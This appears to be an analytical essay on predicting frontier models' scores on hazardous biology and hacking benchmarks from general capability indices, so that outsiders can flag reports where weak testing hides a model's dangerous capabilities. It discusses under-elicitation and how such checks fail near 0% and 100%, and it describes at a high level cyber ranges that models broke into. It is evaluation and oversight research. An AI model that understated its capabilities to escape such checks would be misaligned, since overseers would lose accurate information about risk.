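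The low forecast was for models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and the high forecast also used the best published agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. RE-Bench has only a low forecast because it had no published results from heavily optimised agents. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reviewed a survey of 421 forecasters.

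| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecasts are the right comparison for the best scores, since the best scores don't show what a simple scaffold would have achieved. On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was 6 points too high. The survey's median was also too high. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Developers want high scores on this test, and many optimise their models for it, so a score below a forecast based on dates is poor evidence of weak testing. When even the best developer falls short, the most likely explanation is that the forecast was wrong.

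On Cybench, the high forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that the two Cybench forecasts were close together, and thought this was probably because few people had yet put much effort into eliciting the best performance on it. They had also warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. Both would make the forecast too low. A developer that reported 66% in January 2026 would have matched the forecast, even though the best known result was 82%. If its model could also have scored 82%, the check would have missed the under-elicitation.

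The survey respondents also underestimated Cybench scores, partly because many expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks the respondents overestimated that reluctance. But one published result is enough to set a record, so the record doesn't show whether other developers withheld high scores.

Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, so it isn't fully comparable with the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score about a year before the central forecast but within the interval, which was so wide that almost no result would have counted as an anomaly.

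### A curve near the top of the scores

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. They used about 5,000 existing model results and more than 2,000 new ones, on the same six benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues used for their backtests. Many of the models were modified versions of the same few originals. For example, more than 600 were versions of Llama 3 8B, and all of these were counted as having the same compute.

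For each benchmark, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve meant to sit above 98% of models at every level of compute. Each point by which a model beats the curve counts 49 times as much in the fit as each point by which a model falls short, so weaker models hardly affect it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves reached 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems.

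They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a single strange result can determine the maximum. One modified version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. The cause is unknown, but it may have been trained on the test questions or very similar ones.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested whether the curves stayed accurate by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This measure barely penalises curves that are too high, because a curve far above every model would have 100% of them below it and be off by only 2 points. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. A second measure, which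 does penalise curves that are too high, was also stable on the same four benchmarks.

The mathematics curve kept rising, as developers found ways to get more mathematical ability out of the same compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated 98th percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Among leading proprietary models, scores on a set of graduate-level science questions clearly increased with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not.

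### Where to draw the line for a flag

A 98th-percentile curve helps in judging what a model might be able to do after more training or better elicitation. It would be a bad threshold for flagging reports, because about 98% of models fall below it even if everyone tests honestly. Flagging requires either a low percentile, such as the 2.5th, or a central line with a prediction interval around it.

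Reversing the penalties in the same fitting method can produce a low-percentile curve. But the lowest scores on a public leaderboard include many failed amateur modifications, and a large company could test its model poorly and still score above them. Restricting the reference set to major developers' main releases would solve that problem but leave few models. With 40 models, the expected number below the 2.5th percentile is one, which is too few to locate a curve. A central line uses all 40 models but requires an assumption about how scores spread around it.

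An outsider could also check whether one developer's dangerous capability scores are consistently lower than predicted across several reports, even if no single score falls outside its interval. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used a similar approach with the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. They predicted models' scores from their scores on an older test, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than expected, which could have meant that the questions had leaked into training data. Those models scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily have been chance.

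Only two of the benchmarks in these studies, Cybench and RE-Bench, test dangerous capabilities. METR built RE-Bench to measure how far models can automate AI research. How well compute would predict dangerous capability scores, and for how long, may depend on whether a test mostly measures knowledge or problem-solving. A written virology test is probably more like MMLU-Pro, where the curve was fairly stable, while a hacking exercise is probably more like competition mathematics. If so, a line fitted to hacking scores would need updating more often than one fitted to virology scores.

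## Biology tests and their link to general capability

Scores on tests of hazardous biology correlate closely with general capability across models of very different strength. Most of the evidence comes from two tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Both measure what a model knows, and experts disagree about how well that knowledge indicates the harm the model could help someone cause.

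### What the two tests ask

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks. Each question has four answers, so guessing earns about 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, explain that publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers. The academics and consultants who wrote the questions therefore asked about related knowledge, such as general methods for reconstructing viruses, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The benchmark has 4,157 questions in the paper but 3,668 in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, so anyone comparing scores should check that they come from the same version.

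*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) gives a human expert baseline of 60% on WMDP and reports that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored about 87%. Stronger models have little room to improve on that score.

The VCT is harder and more practical. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, developed it with the Center for AI Safety and 57 virologists. Its 322 questions describe problems from laboratory work, often with an image, and the model must identify what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio uses a multiple-response format, in which the model must select all the correct answers. A question with five statements would have 32 possible combinations, so guessing would earn very little.

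The virologists wrote questions that a web search would not easily answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the expert average of 22.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. The experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialties, so their low average reflects hard questions rather than unfamiliar subjects. o3 outscored 94% of the experts on the same questions.

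Some testers leave out the VCT questions that have images. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used 101 text-only questions, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a text-only score of 52% for its open-weight model Beam. SecureBio measured 52% for GPT-5.5 on the full set. The Beam and GPT-5.5 scores can't go on the same scatter plot, even though both are labelled VCT.

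### The Safetywashing correlations

The best-known measurement of the link between hazardous knowledge and general ability is in *Safetywashing* (2024). Ren, Basart and colleagues wanted to know which AI safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, because a developer could use such a benchmark to present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks, including tests of reasoning, mathematics and medical knowledge, and used the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as a capability score. They then calculated each safety benchmark's rank correlation with this score and, for the 21 models for which they had figures, with training compute.

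| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The minus signs appear because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and on WMDP they treated a model as safer if it answered fewer questions correctly. The share of WMDP biology questions answered correctly therefore had a correlation of +0.875 with general ability. A reader who missed this might wrongly conclude that stronger models know less about weapons.

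The average correlation between pairs of the ordinary benchmarks was only 0.675. A score that combines twelve tests contains less noise than a single test and tends to correlate better with anything, so this lower figure doesn't show that biology is unusually predictable. The models also ranged in size from Qwen 1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range raises any correlation. By the rough formula used earlier for the ECI, even a correlation of 0.875 would leave a typical prediction error of about 48% of the spread in scores.

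When models are closer in general ability, the less capable one can score higher. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 Maverick answered 70.5% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 61.4%, although Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b an ECI almost 8 points higher. Meta used each developer's recommended settings and allowed very long answers, so limited compute is unlikely to explain the result.

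### SecureBio's dashboard and the Bio Capabilities Index

The models tested in Safetywashing are now far behind the best ones. In 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard with more than a dozen measures, covering models from nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio runs each test with the same configuration for every model, which removes a source of error in any reference set built from developers' own figures. It also keeps some questions private and checks whether models do worse on them, which would be a sign that the other questions may have leaked.

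The dashboard combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, built by the same method as the ECI. Comparing the two indices could measure how closely biology follows general ability, with less noise than any single test. SecureBio's announcement gives no index values and does not compare the two. Cai comes closest in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, remarking that trends in other fields seem to line up with those in biology. This is an informed impression, since Cai works on these tests at SecureBio, but not a measured correlation.

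If the Bio Capabilities Index includes the VCT, it would be a poor basis for predicting a VCT score because of the circularity described earlier. It would be more useful to predict the index itself. An outsider could estimate a model's biology index from its general index and ask questions if the actual figure were much lower. A single badly run test would affect this comparison less than one based on that test alone, but a model whose developer had filtered biology out of its training data would also be flagged.

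Refusals can distort scores even when test settings are identical. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions on a SecureBio test of very rare expert knowledge. SecureBio excluded those questions, and the model scored 63.2% on the rest. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would lower the score to about 53%. Excluding refusals can also mislead, because the questions a model does answer may not be typical. This may have happened with Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of a test on dangerous human pathogens. A predicted score is comparable with a reported score only if refusals are handled the same way in both.

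### A worked example with ten models

The following regression is the author's own calculation. It pairs the ten VCT scores in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page on a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, with Epoch AI's index values for the same models. The best straight line on the log-odds scale is

log-odds of the VCT score = −0.584 + 0.0635 × (ECI − 143.03).

For scores near 40%, one extra ECI point goes with a VCT score about 1.5 percentage points higher. To test how well the line predicts a model it was not fitted to, the calculation leaves out each model in turn, refits the line to the other nine, and predicts the missing score.

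| Model | ECI | VCT score | Prediction when left out | Score minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.97 | 48% | 45.9% | +2.1 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 44% | 41.5% | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.93 | 40% | 41.9% | −1.9 |
| o4-mini | 146.40 | 37% | 41.4% | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 38% | 38.2% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.44 | 43% | 37.3% | +5.7 |
| o1 | 142.67 | 35% | 35.3% | −0.3 |
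| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.80 | 31% | 34.4% | −3.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.63 | 28% | 28.4% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 128.80 | 19% | 17.0% | +2.0 |

The correlation is 0.96 and the typical error (root mean square) is 2.9 percentage points. The ECI's own curves typically miss by about 10 points, so this fit is much closer, but ten models provide very little evidence. GPT-4o is far weaker than the rest and strongly influences the fitted line. Without it, the correlation is 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.98. Nine of the ten models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the fit provides almost no evidence about other developers' models.

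The data also have weaknesses. TakeOverBench cites the April 2025 VCT paper as its source, but three of the Claude models came out later, so their scores must come from another source and may reflect different test settings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the calculation uses the ECI of the March 2025 version, the only one of the three listed versions that existed when the paper appeared. Predictions also depend on the index version. Epoch AI has published ECI scores of both 141.96 and 145.91 for GPT-5 mini, and a difference that large would move a VCT prediction by about 6 points.

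GPT-5.5 is a harder test because it is much stronger than all ten models. SecureBio tested a pre-release version at a very high reasoning setting with OpenAI's biology filter switched off, and it scored 52.0% with no refusals. Its ECI of 158.67 gives a predicted log-odds of −0.584 + 0.0635 × 15.64 ≈ 0.41, or a score of 60%, with a 95% prediction interval of 51% to 68%.

The actual score is only just inside the interval. A score two points lower would have been flagged, even though the testing looks careful and independent. The interval is this wide, despite the small errors in the table, because GPT-5.5's index is almost 9 points above that of the strongest reference model.

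The same line can check a developer's own figure. Claude Opus 5 has an ECI of 161.59, which gives a predicted score of 64% and an interval of 55% to 73%. Anthropic reported 59%, which is within the interval, so there is no flag. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 both scored below the centre of their intervals, which may mean that VCT scores rise more slowly at this level than the line predicts. A straight line through the raw percentages predicts 57% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Opus 5, closer to both actual scores. Ten reference models were too few to tell in advance which line would predict better.

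### Knowledge and the ability to cause harm

Even a perfect prediction of a VCT score would predict only how a model answers questions. Li and colleagues make this point about WMDP, where a low-scoring model probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps required to make a weapon.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz. They still doubt that success on either test would translate directly into help for an amateur. Making a biological weapon takes manual skill learned through practice, and it may also take a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Written questions are a poor test of manual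 skill and hardly test the ability to obtain a laboratory.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more worried. They regard the VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, because solving a practical laboratory problem helps a malicious user as much as a legitimate one. Ho and Berg also give reasons not to rely too heavily on the physical obstacles. Expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill a much bigger barrier than others, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that the risk is plausible enough to largely justify Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

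The disagreement is mainly about what a high score means. An unexpectedly low VCT score is still worth questioning, even if a high one would be weak evidence about real attacks.

Tests of practical tasks measure the risk more directly, but their scores may be harder to predict. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench, which has AI agents carry out tasks such as writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 had the highest VCT score that SecureBio had measured, but it set no record on any of the three ABC-Bench tasks. It made simple tool-use errors and partly or fully refused 23% of attempts at one task. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio has been moving beyond tests of biology knowledge towards tests of whether a model expands harmful capabilities. As developers rely more on such tests, a line fitted to VCT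 scores will cover less of the evidence behind their safety decisions.

Prediction from general capability trends already covers only part of companies' biology testing. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest included trials in which people attempted tasks with a model's help, often with too little published detail for outsiders to interpret the results. Companies rarely ran each other's private tests, so for most of those evaluations outsiders would have no reference set for predicting a score.

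## Claude Mythos Preview, and cyber tests that stop at 0% or 100%

The ten virology scores in the previous section's example all lay between 19% and 48%, where a change in ability visibly changes the score. Scores on hacking tests are often near 0% or 100%. One model may fail every attempt to break into a simulated network, and its successor may succeed every time. Scores this extreme are poor evidence of how well the developer tested. Even between the extremes, a carefully tested model can score far from the trend, as one did in 2026.

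### Seven months ahead of the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work, largely because of its hacking ability. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, so Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the ECI method. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws.

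The best models' Cyber-ECI values had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Converting months into index points shows what this could mean for a single score. The best general ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which puts its domain indices on the same scale. Seven months therefore corresponds to roughly 8 points. If each point adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success on some hacking test, and a model exactly on trend would score 50%, then a model 7 months ahead would score 69%. The 90% interval of 3 to 13 months would correspond to scores from 59% to 82%.

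Weak elicitation only lowers scores, so it can't explain a score above the trend. Anthropic's tests on real software also suggest that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. This example therefore shows that a carefully tested model can score about 19 points above the trend. If honest testing could also produce scores that far below the trend, a well-tested model could score 31% and look as if its developer had made little effort to elicit its capabilities. An outsider who dropped Mythos Preview from the reference set as an outlier would get a narrower prediction interval and more false alarms.

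We can't tell from one model how often such departures happen, or whether they are as common below the trend as above it. Epoch also measured the departure from a trend over time, not from a prediction based on general capability. Mythos Preview was also above the earlier trend on Anthropic's internal general index, so a prediction from general capability would probably have accounted for part of the gap.

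Smaller departures from predicted scores are ordinary in both directions. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' results in each field with their general index. The models have done better than expected in software engineering in most generations and worse than expected in mathematics, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general index in mathematics. Anthropic has no obvious reason to hide mathematical ability, so the earlier mathematics scores are examples of shortfalls without a motive.

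A model can also jump ahead in one hacking skill without a clear jump in another. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws than in exploiting them. The serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. In curl, a heavily audited program, the model found just one low-severity flaw. A prediction of its flaw-finding score based on its exploit scores might have been too high.

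### Two versions with the same name

Epoch's result conflicted with reports that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Much of the confusion arose because testers had used two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, versions saved at different stages of training. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the April checkpoint, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger.

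The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the early checkpoint. The institute used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

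GPT-5.5 then completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described the two models as nearly equal. The models were also close on the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

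In the institute's tests, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower and Epoch's wider set of results suggest the improvement is real.

The general index and the reported score must come from the same version of the model, because a mismatch could easily cause a false alarm. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports outside testers' results for a snapshot that it identifies as early, including a failure to complete an industrial range. An outsider who overlooked that detail and predicted the score from the April version's general index would have found a shortfall even if the testing was sound.

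A second weakness of the early comparisons was that many of the tests were close to saturation. Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were hard enough to show the gap between GPT-5.5 and the April checkpoint.

### How a loss of ability disappears near 0% and 100%

Because the curve behind the ECI is S-shaped, a large gap in ability can barely change the scores. The table shows how much the score falls at different points on the curve if weak testing always lowers the log-odds of success by 1.

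| Score with careful testing | Score with weak testing | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 3.9% | 6.1 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 |
| 98% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.8 |

Equally poor testing can lower a score by 23 points, which would stand out in many comparisons, or by only 1 point, which would not.

Every row has the same loss on the log-odds scale, but converting to that scale adds no information and magnifies random error near 0% and 100%. If a model makes n independent attempts and its chance of success is p, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). With 100 attempts, that is 0.20 at a 50% success rate and 0.71 at 2% or 98%. A loss of 1 is then five standard errors at 50% but only 1.4 at 2% or 98%, where chance could easily account for it.

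The log-odds of a score of exactly 0% or 100% are infinite. A common workaround is to add half a success and half a failure to the results. Zero successes in 10 attempts then gives log-odds of −3.0, while zero in 100 gives −5.3, so two models that both scored 0% would be far apart on the chart because one made more attempts. Fitting the curve directly to the counts of successes and failures makes the workaround unnecessary, but the counts still can't show how far a model's ability is below the range the test can measure.

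### The ceiling

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, the set of hacking exercises for which forecasters had underestimated the best score at the end of 2025. The model solved every task in all ten attempts. Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be informative about the best models. A more capable model would get the same score, so Cybench can no longer help to predict results on harder tests.

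A test can also saturate well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. In CyberGym, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 past software flaws and must write code that triggers each one. Epoch found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague, so it treated 95% as the highest possible score. In ExploitGym, a model must use a known flaw to take full control of what a program runs. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow this, so Epoch set the maximum at 65%.

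The log-odds should then measure the distance to the true maximum, using ln(p / (c − p)), where p is the score and c is the highest possible score. For a model that scores 60% on ExploitGym, the ordinary log-odds are 0.4, which looks like the middle of the range. The corrected value is ln(60 / (65 − 60)) ≈ 2.5, which is close to the ceiling. If an outsider ignored the maximum and predicted 80% for the next model, even a perfect performance would look 15 points too low.

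The highest achievable score on a test is often uncertain. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which is 87% of the maximum Epoch assumed. Epoch suspects the true maximum is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model might crash the program through a different flaw and get no credit. The exact maximum mattered less for ExploitGym, where Epoch's results barely changed for any assumed maximum of 50% or more.

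Grading mistakes can lower scores too. Anthropic found that its Cybench software had marked some successful answers as wrong, and it warned that its corrected figures might differ from those it had published. A comparison with the old figures could have shown a shortfall caused by the grading rather than by the model or the elicitation.

### The floor

CyScenarioBench has the opposite problem, in that some models score 0%. The test, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, requires a model to carry a long attack through several stages, and only complete runs count. Epoch lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0%.

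Irregular confirmed to Epoch that the different developers' figures are comparable, so a difference in scoring is an unlikely explanation. But a score of 0% doesn't show whether a model was nowhere near succeeding, repeatedly failed at the last step, or was poorly elicited.

Whether to question a score of 0% depends on the predicted score. Suppose a developer reports no successes in 30 independent attempts. A sound test would produce that result about 40% of the time if the predicted success rate was 3%, but less than 1% of the time if it was 15%. Repeated attempts at the same few scenarios are not independent, so in practice a zero would be less surprising under the 15% prediction than this calculation suggests.

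Scores near 0% are also hard to predict. Anthropic's three scores come from one developer whose models are strong at hacking, so they are a poor guide to the point at which another developer's models should start to succeed. Results of 0% from other models help only a little, because each one sets an upper limit on a model's measured ability but no lower limit.

### Time horizons and the token limit

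The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons for hacking, as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

Models may use at most 2.5 million tokens on each task, while the institute allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. The institute keeps the lower limit fixed so that a newer model can't get a longer horizon just because testers gave it more tokens. The limit understates what models can do, probably more so for recent models, which gain the most from extra tokens. A fixed limit is still mostly acceptable for spotting anomalies, since a shortfall is easier to interpret when every model had the same limit.

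In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At those rates, horizons would grow 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold in a year. The newer estimate looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Leaving out one model at a time is a sensible way to check whether a trend depends on a single past model, but it doesn't test whether the next model will follow the trend.

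Those two models also made the horizon hard to estimate. The institute had only six tasks that would take experts eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit. To find an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the success rate to fall below 80%. Without them, a horizon of 15 hours and one of 100 hours might fit the results about equally well.

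### From no successes to success every time

The institute's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

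The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. These conditions limit what the results imply about attacks on real companies, but they don't explain the contrast between the models.

A forecast based on earlier results would have put GPT-6 Astra's score near 0%, so if a developer had tested such a model badly and reported 0%, nobody would have had grounds to question it. Even the institute's 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol may understate the model's ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to the institute, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

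Sudden gains of this kind can come from steady improvement in the underlying skill when testers record only complete successes. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed on the first try, a model that completes each step 90% of the time will complete the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. This is only a rough illustration, because real models can retry a failed step or find another route.

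Other tests of the same two models gave much less dramatic results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares them on CyScenarioBench, on a set of shorter tasks, and on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. The last column, added here, gives the change in log-odds where neither score is 0% or 100%.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
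| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | not defined |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% | not defined |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | not defined |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% | 0.04 |

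The small gain on simulated network attacks may just reflect the ceiling, since even the improvement seen on CyScenarioBench would have raised the score only from 94% to about 98%. The ceiling doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's result on evasion, where both scores were in the middle of the range. A prediction based on its other hacking scores would have been too high, even though an outside company ran the test in cooperation with the developer. Using log-odds removes the distortion caused by the shape of the curve, but different skills can still improve at different rates.

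### Harder tests and partial credit

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one has not helped for long. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it on its first use. ExploitBench still separated the best models in June 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model later scored 100% on it, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin used extra training and human expertise to do this.

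A new test also has no reference set until older models have been run on it, and if they all score 0%, there is still no line to fit. Rebuilding a test with new security flaws makes it difficult again, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. The institute plans to separate two starting points in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, so the current results may not be comparable with later ones.

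Designers can't reliably judge difficulty in advance either. Irregular grouped FrontierCyber's tasks by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones. A test with tasks across a broad range of difficulty is therefore safer than one aimed at a single level.

Partial credit can show progress on tests that models can't yet finish. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* counts how many of the 32 steps each model completed in a cyber range called The Last Ones. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither model completed the range, so both would have scored 0% if only full success counted. An outsider could fit a trend to the step counts and might notice a model that completed far fewer steps than the trend predicted.

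But some steps are harder than others. The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. Getting stuck at one step can also leave the skills needed for later steps untested. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment beyond that network.

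Anthropic tested whether models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, giving half a point for partial control and a full point for running arbitrary code. Each model made 250 attempts, starting from 50 groups of crashes. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, so the attempts provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly scored higher, perhaps because it stopped spending effort on flaws it could identify but not exploit. Small changes to a test can therefore move a score in ways that no index of general capability would predict.

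Time and cost can still distinguish models that all reach 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An outsider could predict time and cost instead of the success rate if the models ran under similar conditions and developers published the figures.

### Pooled scores and limits on flagging

Pooling several tests reduces the distortion from any one test's floor or ceiling. In the Cyber-ECI, tests that some models have saturated still help rank weaker models, and harder tests separate the strongest ones. Mythos Preview's advantage came largely from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the institute's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, a set of attacks on financial programs. An index made only from Cybench and CyberGym would have left out much of that advantage.

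Even with about fifteen benchmarks, the 90% interval for Mythos Preview was ten months wide. The benchmarks also measure success differently. Some count single attempts, while SCONE-Bench gives credit if any of 8 attempts succeeds and OpenAI's private ranges allow 16. Epoch left out the first successes on Cooling Tower because the institute had published no average number of steps for them. If weak testing affects all of a developer's hacking scores, pooling can't reveal it, so evaluators would still need a prediction from general capability.

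Another remedy is to avoid flagging scores where the test can't support a judgement. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a related rule, under which Epoch calculates a domain index only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, after adjusting for each benchmark's true maximum.

When flagging reports, outsiders should apply the limits to the predicted score, not the reported one. If they ignored every reported score below 5%, a developer could escape the check by testing so badly that its model scored 0%. Outsiders have good reason to question a reported 0% if the prediction was 40%, but none if it was 3%.

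The lower limit matters more than the upper one, because a model with a predicted score of 3% has almost no room to fall short. If a developer now reported 60% on Cybench for a model stronger than Mythos Preview, with a predicted score of 98%, the shortfall would be obvious. But an outsider can't detect moderately weak testing at the ceiling, since it might lower the score by only 2 or 3 points.

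Whoever runs the check should publish its limits before seeing the scores and list reports outside those limits as unchecked. For GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, the correct entry before the test would have been "no useful prediction possible." Recording a reported 0% as a pass would have given false reassurance about a model that could break into the network every time.

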